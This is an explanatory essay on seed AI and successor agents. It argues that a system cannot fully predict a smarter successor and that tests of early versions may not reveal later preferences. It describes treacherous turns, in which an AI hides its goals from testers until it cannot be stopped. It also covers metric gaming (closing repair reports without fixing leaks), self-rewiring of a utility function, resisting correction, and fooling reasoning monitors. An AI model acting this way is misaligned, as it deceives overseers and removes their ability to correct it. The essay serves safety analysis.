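# Why an AI Cannot Reliably Predict Its Successor's Choices, and Why Testing a Seed AI's Preferences May Come Too Late

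## What a seed AI is, and what testing or predicting one would mean

A seed AI is an initial AI system that can improve its own design or design more capable versions of itself. People would build the first version and could take their time examining it. The system itself would produce the later versions, which would have most of the influence on the world because they would be more capable. AI safety researchers have claimed that a seed AI cannot work out in advance everything a more capable version will choose. They have also claimed that developers may learn little about later versions' goals by testing the first, and may get better evidence only once those later versions are running.

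The idea of a machine that designs better machines is older than the term "seed AI". According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician Irving John Good set it out in a 1965 paper. Yampolskiy quotes his argument in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

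Good assumed that as a machine becomes more intelligent, its ability to design machines improves by a comparable margin. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption explicit. In Chalmers's version, a system AI₀ produces a slightly more capable AI₁, AI₁ does the same in turn, and after n generations AIₙ is superintelligent, provided that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. That condition need not hold. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs and is given its own code as input. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more passes no further gain is possible. He reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that avoid these diminishing returns because they also improve their ability to improve themselves.

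In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) added that such a system could at first improve only minor parts of itself, and only where programmers supplied a clear measure of performance. If that is right, the system does least at the stage when people can most easily supervise it.

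LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for a system that rewrites itself without human intervention. Some 2026 software does at least part of what a seed AI would do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) describes pipelines in which an agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch or a rewritten prompt, and an automated gate accepts or rejects the change before it takes effect. Whether such a pipeline also gets better at improving itself is a separate question.

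### Why changing oneself amounts to building a successor

A successor is the agent that results when a system modifies itself or builds another agent to pursue its goals. When a program updates itself, it is more useful here to treat the old version, p, and the new version, q, as two programs. The last thing p does is decide to install q, and from then on q makes the choices. Any goals or safeguards p had carry over only if p put them into q. The same is true if q runs on another machine and p shuts down.

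Moser and colleagues build this into their notation. They number every program and write V(p,q) = 1 when the gate approves the step from p to q. The formula does not record whether q is "the same" agent as p. Yampolskiy reaches a similar view on practical grounds. After enough rewriting, most of the original code will be gone, so it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggests describing the process as an attempt to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

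Handing over can happen on a very small scale. Yudkowsky's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. Thinking longer makes sense only if the further thoughts will be directed at winning, but the player cannot know in advance what they will be.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that building a new agent raises the problem of value loading, or getting the intended goals into the agent, more directly than delegating to one's future self does. A self-modifying program already has its old goals and can try to copy them.

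### Policy and outcome preferences

A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. It is different from the agent's outcome preferences, which are how the agent ranks the states of the world that its actions could bring about.

Suppose two neighbours take the 8.10 train to work every weekday. She ranks outcomes by how early she reaches her desk, and he ranks them by whether he gets half an hour with a friend who rides the same train. For a year nobody could tell them apart by their actions. Then each buys a car, which is faster than the train, and she starts driving to work while he keeps taking the train. Their policies differed all along, because a policy also covers the situation "owns a car". But that situation had not come up during the year, so an observer would have seen only the part of each policy on which the two rankings agree.

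The car also changed her behaviour without changing her preferences. Likewise, a successor could rank outcomes exactly as its predecessor did and still act quite differently, because it has options the predecessor lacked or can find plans the predecessor couldn't.

Words such as "prefer", "want" and "know" are shorthand when applied to software. A system's preferences are a ranking of outcomes, which may be an explicit scoring function in the code or only the pattern that best summarises the system's choices. A system "knows" what its successor will do if it can compute the right answer.

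It also matters that the ranking concerns the world and not the system's view of it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an agent scored by the amount of diamond in its environment after it has acted. If the score depended only on the agent's observations, a very effective agent could score well by taking control of its own sensors, even if there were no diamond.

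### Four ways to learn about a system

Watching a system's behaviour means running it in real conditions and recording what it does. The record is reliable for the behaviour it covers, and it can reveal behaviour that was not expected. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell published in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects designs over many rounds, to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

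Simulating a system means running a copy or a model of it inside a model of its surroundings. This lets developers test situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. But a simulation contains only what its makers put into it, so a virtual circuit board with no radio reception would never have led to Bird and Layzell's result. A simulation must also stop eventually. Moser and colleagues therefore distinguish a program's true score, J, which may depend on behaviour with no time limit, from a bounded score, J_T. A simulation can compute J_T, but a high J_T does not guarantee a high J.

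Inspecting the design means reasoning from how the system works to what it will tend to do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they could see how it searched the tree of possible continuations. This gave them, as Yudkowsky puts it, a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win. Such inspection is easiest when programmers wrote the goal into the code, as they can with checkmate, because a system that learned its goals from data may have no line of code that states them.

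To prove something about a system is to derive, from a full description of its program, what it does in every case the description covers. Engineers already use formal methods for autopilot software. Soares and Fallenstein think similar techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they regard an artificial general that must run a whole war as a different problem. The general has far more autonomy and more ways to devise unexpected strategies. Proof is also limited in principle by Rice's theorem of 1953, to which Moser and colleagues relate their own results. For any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can always halt and correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, so a designer can look for a design that allows such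 a proof.

Watching or simulating a system shows what it chose in a particular situation. Inspection and proof give general statements about the system, which can be well founded even when its particular choices are unknown.

### Formal systems, proof and soundness

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. The rules are mechanical, so a computer can apply them. A common example is Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about software, because every program is a finite string of symbols and can be encoded as a number.

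A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. If the statement "program q, given the input 0, halts and outputs 1" is true, writing out the steps of the run proves it. The statement "program q never outputs 1, whatever the input" covers infinitely many runs, so proving it requires reasoning from the program's structure. Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness implies that some true statements of this second kind have no proof in Peano arithmetic.

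A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true. Checking its proofs does not establish soundness, because a valid proof can rest on a false axiom. Suppose a system for reasoning about an aircraft has the axiom "the altitude sensor never errs" and uses it to prove that the autopilot never descends below 300 metres. The proof may be valid, but if the sensor can err, the axiom is false, the system is unsound, and the aircraft may fly into a hill. Such a system need not contradict itself, so freedom from contradiction is a weaker property than soundness.

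Soundness becomes pressing when one agent hands over to another. An agent that acts on proofs can approve a single action by checking a single proof, but to approve a successor it has to approve in advance every proof the successor will ever act on. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an agent that, before modifying itself, would want any theorem it proves afterwards to be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to the obvious method of meeting that requirement.

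Moser and colleagues use the word differently. They call a gate sound if every update it accepts is a real improvement, meaning that V(p,q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p). Soundness in this sense is a property of a procedure for accepting programs, and a gate could have it without using formal proofs.

### The two claims, step by step

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Neither claim appears there as a numbered argument, but the steps are easy to lay out. The prediction claim concerns what the system can know about its successor:

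- P1. A seed AI must approve or reject a successor before that successor takes over.
- P2. The successor is more capable: in some situations it finds better actions than the seed AI could find.
- P3. If the seed AI could work out beforehand what the successor would do in every situation, it could choose the same actions itself, and the successor would not be more capable.
- P4. So, from P2 and P3, the seed AI cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation.
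- P5. So, from P1 and P4, if the seed AI approves the successor, it must do so on general grounds, without knowing all of its choices.

The argument depends mostly on P3. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the observation behind it after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The observation is now called Vinge's principle.

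The testing claim concerns what the developers can learn, and when:

- T1. Before a successor exists, developers can test only earlier versions, and only in situations that they can set up.
- T2. A more capable successor will have options that no tested version had.
- T3. The behaviour of an early version in tests fits more than one set of outcome preferences, and these may disagree about the new options.
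- T4. So, from T1 to T3, good test results for an early version leave open how the successor will rank the outcomes within its reach.
- T5. Developers who rely on tests alone can settle the matter only by running the successor.
- T6. A highly capable system may be hard to correct once it is running.
- T7. So, from T4 to T6, the decisive evidence may arrive too late to act on.

This argument combines two points that Soares and Fallenstein make separately. They hold that when mistakes could be catastrophic, extensive testing and a gut feeling that the system will keep working in other settings are not enough. They also warn that a system on its way to superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the best human minds in practically every field) could acquire hardware, alter its software and create more agents, leaving its programmers with little control.

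The prediction claim and the testing claim could each be true without the other. Deep Blue's programmers were in the position P5 describes, since they had to approve a player whose moves they could not predict. But the testing claim barely applied to them. Every version of the machine had the same legal moves available, so a weaker version's games were fair evidence that a stronger one would also play to win. Now suppose a seed AI could foresee every choice its successor would make. The prediction claim would be false, but the developers would still have only the seed AI's report of what it foresaw. That report would be more behaviour from the first version and, like the rest, could have several explanations.

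Soares and Fallenstein worried about how superintelligence might come about. They thought it likely that people would not specify such a system directly, but would specify a generally intelligent system that would then create a superintelligent one "either anew or via self-modification". In that case, the outcome depends on how well the initial system reasons about its successors. The developers could not simply leave the whole problem to that system, because an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor choice for removing that incentive.

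As a remedy, they proposed seeking a formal understanding of which problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. They conceded that the second part would have to wait until practical systems existed. They were similarly cautious about the logical models in which they studied successors. In MIRI's *New report*, which announced their follow-up paper, Fallenstein and Soares call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proof because it seemed the best formal model then available of an agent that reasons about a successor in general terms, without listing its actions.

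## Why tests of the first version may not show what later versions want

Tests of an early version of an AI may not show what later versions want, because the early version can do so little. Yudkowsky made this point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter in which he criticised a 2001 proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and designers to use what the machines had learned as the basic motivation of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky considered a system that tried to produce smiling faces. Early on, it might have no way to produce them except by doing the tasks people set it. A superintelligent version with its own molecular factories could fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, if its image classifier accepted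 those too. The classifier would be the same at both stages, but the developers would have run their tests at the early one.

Understanding what the programmers meant will change an AI's behaviour only if its code already gives their meaning some weight. A common objection is that such a clever system would realise what they meant. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* asks how an AI could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still treat a smiley face as evidence of happiness. Yudkowsky answers that the code is the AI, so nobody hands the code to the AI for checking.

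In his chapter he also tells a story about the US Army, though he warns it may be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing on the held-back half, though good practice, couldn't reveal this because the coincidence ran through all 200 photographs. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not apply in general to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. By 2004 he had also replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement help to train the recogniser.

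### An example with two utility functions

A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score, and the system ranks outcomes from highest score to lowest. Suppose a water company uses a program to decide where to send its repair crews. Customers report leaks, and a crew closes a report once it has mended the pipe. The developers want the program to rank outcomes by the number of leaks mended (function A), but training may instead have taught it to rank them by the number of reports closed (function B). In either case, the program chooses the option with the highest score.

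| Option | Which version has it | Function A: leaks mended | Function B: reports closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send no crews | Both | 0 | 0 |
| Send crews in the order the reports came in | Both | 4 | 4 |
| Send crews by the shortest route | Both | 6 | 6 |
| Mark all 40 reports as closed in the database | Successor only | 0 | 40 |

The first version sends crews by the shortest route whether it has function A or function B. A successor that can edit the database will do the same under A, but under B it will close all 40 reports and leave the pipes leaking.

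By Bayes' theorem, the developers' odds on A against B after the tests equal their odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(results | A) / P(results | B). Both functions make the observed choice certain, so each test has a ratio of 1, and n tests together have a ratio of 1ⁿ = 1. Developers who start with odds of four to one in favour of A will still have those odds after any number of tests.

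The tests are still useful. If the program had a third function that counted the kilometres the crews drove, it would choose the longest route, and one test would reveal this. Tests rule out every function that favours a different option in at least one test. But they cannot distinguish between functions that rank the same option first every time, even if those functions give different scores.

Developers who think of the database option can test for it by giving the program access to a dummy database. The test would then reveal Function B at once, unless the program had a reason to hide it. The remaining difficulty is options that nobody has thought of, which a more capable successor is more likely to find.

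### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

If a system fails in a fraction p of situations, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and 3,000 tests, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. So 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

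The calculation works only if the tests and the later uses are random draws from the same collection of situations. Yudkowsky explains this condition in *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Drawing balls from one barrel gives a statistical guarantee about further draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a different one. At the water company, a program with function B could pass all 3,000 tests and then fail every time once it had access to the database. That would not contradict the bound, because no test had included such access.

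Yudkowsky accepts that the contents of one barrel can be evidence about the contents of another. Nobody can prove by logic that electrons had the same mass after 1 January 2017 as before it, but it would be foolish to doubt it. Anyone who distrusts tests of an early AI therefore needs specific reasons to think the later one will behave differently. He thinks there are many such reasons, and that people who expect alignment to be difficult should rate their surprise at about one out of ten if a well-behaved early system turned out badly.

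### What changes as a system improves itself

Yudkowsky uses the term "context disaster" for a case in which a system does good while it is weak and harm once it becomes more capable, even though its decision procedure may not have changed. In his example, the smile-producing system learns to tickle people, and the programmers stop it from producing smiles that way. They leave its aim unchanged, however, and a later version works out that heroin would produce far more of what its utility function counts as happiness.

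There is also a statistical problem, which Arbital calls Goodhart's Curse. Suppose the system's utility function equals what people really value plus an error that varies from option to option. Choosing the option with the highest score tends to select a large error in its favour. With ten equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the winning option's score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a million options, the figure is about 4.9. A system that compares more options therefore tends to choose one with a larger error, even if its utility function has not changed.

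New concepts can have a similar effect. A system that gives simpler explanations of the world a higher probability may at first consider only ordinary ones. A later version might consider explanations in which the universe is enormously larger. These would be improbable, but they could dominate its decisions because so much would be at stake if they were true.

Self-improvement can also alter the preferences themselves. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI will use its present preferences to decide what its future preferences should be. Suppose training has given an AI an impulse towards curiosity but no attachment to that impulse. The AI might conclude that it can calculate the value of new information directly, and so delete the impulse.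 Developers who had seen curiosity in the early version would not find it in the later one.

An AI would have good reason to correct a false belief about biology, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares see no similar reason for it to change a goal that people find strange. If an AI wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it can see that having this goal leads to more such cheesecakes, which by its own standard is a reason to keep the goal.

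They also think small differences at the start of self-modification could grow into large ones. They support this with an analogy to several people they know who trace their adult philosophy to one thought on one day in early childhood. Such memories may be unreliable, and an AI's development may be less haphazard than a child's. The argument about new options is stronger because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how preferences change.

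### When the system understands the test

These failures can all happen without the system knowing that it is being tested. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes one that requires this knowledge. In his scenario, self-driving vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as their software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. Its behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence grows, and they release it, with disastrous results.

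Bostrom calls this reversal the treacherous turn. If a system has goals its developers would reject, knows they would alter it if they found out, and expects to become more powerful later, it can serve those goals best by behaving as the developers hope until they can no longer intervene. Bostrom adds that the system might not need to survive, because it could malfunction in a reassuring way, expecting the engineers to draw the wrong lesson and build a replacement with a similar goal.

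He also applies the term to a case that begins without deception. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do so only by giving good advice, being pleasant and making money. Later it finds that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already strong enough, it uses them; if not, it may hide the idea for a while.

The two routes to disaster look the same during testing. Arbital distinguishes them by what the system itself expects. Let V measure what people really value, with V = 0 if the system is never run. In the table, a plus sign means the expected value of V is above zero.

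| Route | Developers' expectation during testing | System's expectation during testing | System's expectation once it has more options |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options | + | + | − |
| Treacherous turn | + | − | − |

In a treacherous turn, the system already expects a result that people would regard as bad. It may still expect everything to go well until it acts, so its short-term behaviour can be sincerely helpful.

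In the water company's dummy database, a program with function B that recognised the test could pass up 40 closed reports in order to close thousands later. The test would then not reveal its preference, even with the decisive option added. Yudkowsky compares this to expecting a billion dollars on Wednesday from a stranger who may be a con man. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because an honest donor and a con man would both hand them over, which makes the likelihood ratio close to one to one.

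However, it is that close only if the deception is nearly perfect. Suppose a system with function B had a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through 300 tests undetected would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a clean record would favour function A by roughly twenty to one. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on how often a system recognises tests, which AI laboratories now try to measure.

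The philosopher John Danaher objected that, on Bostrom's view, good behaviour may always be a pretence, so no amount of observation could rule out a treacherous turn. He compared this to arguing that a benevolent God may have hidden reasons for permitting malaria. Yudkowsky accepted the point for the short-term results of a system's outward behaviour, but rejected the comparison. He argued that it is much easier to see why a con man would cultivate a warm handshake than how malaria would serve a benevolent purpose. He also does not think the doubt is permanent, since developers could look for evidence in a system's reasoning as well.

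### When correction is no longer possible

Discovering a successor's preferences late would be tolerable if developers could still change them. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished a period when programmers can edit an AI without its consent from a later one when they cannot, and would have to rely on the goals they had already put in. His *Context disaster* article concludes that developers must correct any fatal flaw before it becomes apparent.

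Soares and Fallenstein explain why a system might resist correction without any instinct for self-defence. A system that ranks outcomes by its present preferences will usually expect worse outcomes if someone replaces those preferences. Penalising deception or manipulation may not help, because the system could look for ways to resist that the programmers' definitions of those words don't cover. *The Problem*, an essay on AI risk, adds that digital systems can change themselves much faster than people can. That could leave little time to examine each version.

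Greater capability alone does not make a successor impossible to correct. A successor might outperform its developers at programming and still run on computers that they can switch off. Evidence from the running successor would then take considerable resources to obtain, but the developers could still use it. The evidence would come too late only if the successor were both able and motivated to prevent changes, and nobody has shown at what level of capability that would happen.

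### Would a successor keep the same goals?

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. It judges a proposed change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If he is right, developers have less reason to fear that a seed AI will turn into a system with different preferences.

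Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these utilities, discounted by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step into the future. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

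Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on its value function, the rule it uses to estimate total future utility. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, based on good play earning an average of 0.6 per step and careless play earning 0.1.

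| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy assumed for future actions | Total without the change | Total with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 1 |

A hedonistic agent changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by the agent's own measure, no policy can score higher than one that always switches to a utility function that returns 1. The agent may then stop caring about chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting the high score.

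The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It predicts its future as though its present policy would continue however it changed itself, so it gives the same score to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It could therefore ruin its own program by accident.

Only the realistic agent refuses for the right reason. It foresees that its altered self would play carelessly, and it judges that play by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by that original function. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy makes no changes to itself. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that settle ties arbitrarily, so the result does not depend on which one the agent starts with.

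The proof makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows what each self-modification would do and optimises perfectly from the start. It covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later policy might behave badly in others. It also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports the state of the board, because that would change the player's inputs but not its utility function.

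Goal preservation weakens T4, the step from good early tests to uncertainty about how the successor will rank outcomes, because the successor will not acquire new preferences if the conditions hold. It does not affect T3, the premise that early behaviour fits more than one set of preferences. A realistic agent will pass on its utility function whether that is A or B, and the developers still won't be able to tell from the tests which it has. Goal preservation also supports T6, the premise that correction may be difficult. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic agent will resist if its designers try to fix a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will want to stop learning.

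### Agents whose preferences are not settled

The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single utility function to preserve. Suppose an agent prefers a fast successor to a careful one, a careful one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a fast one. No utility function can represent these preferences. The agent's choice of successor may depend on which two it compares last, so we can't use Omohundro's argument to predict which goals will survive.

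An AI's preferences may not carry over to its successor even if they are consistent. Arbital's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected score is good enough. It will approve another satisficer as its successor, but it may also approve a maximiser, which always seeks the highest score, because a maximiser can be expected to do well enough too. In that case, the very next version would lack the satisficer's restraint.

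People's preferences can also change when a means becomes partly an end. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries and, after a hundred trips, becomes fond of the drive. They expect AIs to have complications of their own, and they think an AI that modifies itself for long enough will probably reach a reflective equilibrium, in which its main preferences hardly change any more. From then on, goal preservation would describe the AI well. A seed AI might be far from that equilibrium, and then even a perfectly accurate measurement of its preferences could be out of date after a few modifications.

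Developers will find it harder to predict the later choices of an agent that has no firm goal. This may be less of a problem for control, because an agent with no firm goal to protect may also have less reason to resist correction.

### Testing in small steps and looking inside

Developers can increase a system's capability gradually, from weak to superintelligent, and test every version. Automated pipelines already test individual changes. Gradual testing weakens T2, the premise that a successor has options no tested version had, because each version would add only a few new options. It may also catch a system that is not yet good at hiding its aims. For example, developers would be warned if the smile-producing AI started pushing people's mouths into smiles with robot fingers.

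Programmers who notice misbehaviour still have to respond to it well. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who find the incident cute, or who patch it and go on. If they patch it, the AI could learn that visible misbehaviour leads people to edit its goals, and a slightly more capable version could act on that. He also warns about strict tests that no available system can pass. Someone who tried to write a sorting program by generating random code and discarding the failures would find that almost everything failed. A project whose systems kept failing like this might get frustrated enough to lower its standards.

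Testing after each small improvement helps most when capability also grows in small steps and each test includes the new options. A modest improvement that gives a system access to many new tools could violate both conditions.

T3 is weaker if developers can examine a system's internals, since two systems that behave alike may work differently inside. At the water company, a programmer who could read the utility function would see whether it counted mended leaks or closed reports, and would need no further tests. For this reason, Yudkowsky limits his argument in *Context disaster* mainly to outward behaviour. He suggests monitoring an AI's reasoning and keeping a record that the AI cannot erase, so that developers can detect its first intention to hide anything.

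Like testing, that method can fail, because a system that can influence what its monitors see could make its recorded reasoning as misleading as its behaviour. The developers would have to start recording before the system could do this, and they would have to understand the record.

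## Why a system cannot work out a smarter successor's choices in advance

Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses this example to explain Vinge's principle: an agent that designs another agent must usually approve the design without knowing the exact choices the new agent will make. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way and found that he could not continue past the point where machines became more intelligent than people.

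Deep Blue's programmers could still tell from its design that it was trying to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they also become more confident that it will win, but less confident about what it will play next.

### Knowing a successor in general terms

Vingean reflection is reasoning in general terms about an agent whose particular choices you cannot predict. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a trip to a new city, where you might plan the driving route beforehand but not your steps. Standard decision theory hides the problem because it assumes an agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Such an agent could deduce its whole future policy from the fact that the policy will be optimal, so it would never have to trust choices it couldn't predict.

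In logical terms, Yudkowsky's requirement is that the designer refer to the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "for every" and "there is". Suppose the water company's scheduling program designs a successor that compares a million schedules instead of a thousand. The successor starts with the schedule the old program would have chosen and replaces it only with one that has a higher predicted number of mended leaks. Without knowing which schedule the successor will choose, the old program can prove that, for every schedule s, if the successor chooses s, the predicted number of mended leaks for s is at least as high as for the old program's own choice.

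To prove this, the old program needs a description of how the successor ranks schedules and chooses among them, but not a list of the leaks customers will report next year. But the guarantee covers only predicted leaks, so Goodhart's Curse can still make the chosen schedule worse than it looks.

In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such general knowledge is harder to obtain than the chess example makes it seem. If a system's utility function is only a summary of what the system does, one has to predict its behaviour before writing the function down. If the system learned its goals in training, the developers may be wrong about what it learned. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor once it has red paint. They grant that engineers would solve the problem by building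 in a goal, but consider this a fantasy for the systems most likely to reach general intelligence. The objection is serious for a seed AI produced by training, but has little force against the scheduling program, whose code specifies how it ranks schedules.

### Three obstacles to exact prediction

An exact prediction may fail for three reasons, which people often confuse. The predictor may lack the skill to find the choices the other system would find (capability). It may not have long enough to work through the other system's computation (time). Or the other system may read the forecast and act against it (self-reference). The table shows which reasons apply to each of four predictors.

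| Predictor and target | Capability | Cost | Self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess amateur without a computer, predicting Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | No |
| A copy of Deep Blue on identical hardware, predicting Deep Blue | No | Yes | No |
| The same program on much faster hardware, predicting Deep Blue | No | No | No |
| A very fast computer, predicting a program that reads the forecast and does the opposite | No | No | Yes |

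### Capability

Predicting every move a better player makes requires being able to play as well as that player, but many moves are easy to predict. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. The prediction claim is therefore only that a seed AI cannot foresee its successor's choices in every situation, though it might foresee most of them.

A system can sometimes check a choice that it could not have found. Few people could find the two prime factors of a twelve-digit number by hand, but anyone given the factors can check them by multiplying. A seed AI could check its successor's answers this way, but only after the successor had produced them. Such checks would not help with a plan whose results take years to appear.

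A system's greater capability doesn't prevent statistical forecasts of its behavior either. A beginner who has seen Deep Blue's results can reasonably estimate its chance of winning its next game. A copy of a program also has enough skill to predict the original's choices, because two copies that contain no randomness, start in the same state and receive the same input produce the same output.

Even a much weaker predictor could work out a successor's choices if it had the successor's code and unlimited time. A patient person could carry out Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and arrive at its exact move without understanding chess. For this reason, Arbital limits its claim about predicting a chess program's moves to people working without a machine's help.

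### Cost

Without a shortcut, simulating a computation takes about as long as running it. Suppose a successor performs 10¹⁵ steps for each decision, and the seed AI's hardware performs 10¹² steps a second. Simulating one decision then takes at least 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The seed AI could do this for a few important decisions. But if situations differ in just 40 yes-or-no details, there are 2⁴⁰ possible situations, or about 1.1 trillion. Simulating the successor in each, one after another, would take about 35 million years.

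Some computations have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes a million steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 at once. For other computations, complexity theory guarantees that no other method is much faster.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple procedure can predict whether a highly intelligent AI will behave safely. Their premise is that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty. If such a procedure existed, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply it to itself and know a result of its deliberation in advance, which would contradict the premise.

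They find the premise intuitively plausible but do not prove it. They accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille, but think this would take far more computation than making the choice. They also concede that the argument does not rule out probabilistic forecasts, since a person can be fairly confident, without thinking about it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner.

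The argument has another gap, because a system can know something about the result of its deliberation without knowing the result itself. The water company's new program could prove that it will never choose a schedule with a lower prediction than the old program's, but it would still have to search to find out which schedule it will choose.

### Self-reference

Suppose a program P takes any other program and always predicts, in finite time, whether that program will output 0 or 1. The following program, D, runs P before producing its own output. A standard technique lets D contain a description of its own code, so D can run P on that code.

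```
program D:
    forecast = P(D)
    if forecast = 0: output 1
    if forecast = 1: output 0
```

If P predicts 0, D outputs 1, and if P predicts 1, D outputs 0, so P is wrong in both cases. The only other possibility is that P never answers, in which case D waits forever and P has made no prediction. More intelligence or faster hardware would not help P. D needs no intelligence, since it consists of three lines and a call to P.

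A different program, Q, can predict D correctly every time by running P on D and reversing the answer, provided that D never calls Q. Every predictor therefore fails on some program, though not all on the same one. P could also predict D's output correctly if it gave D one answer and a human observer the other.

A seed AI faces this obstacle only if its forecast can influence the successor. A more capable successor could probably reconstruct the forecast, especially if it inherited the forecasting code. Even then, the successor would need a reason to do the opposite of what was forecast, and if it had the same preferences as the seed AI, it would often have none. Moser and colleagues use the same kind of self-reference to prove a limit on gates.

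### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which limits general methods for deciding what programs do, also depends on self-reference. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs the command "open valve". For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, discards its output, and then outputs "open valve". The new program outputs the command exactly when M halts, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program halts. No program can do that in every case, because another program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, as D does.

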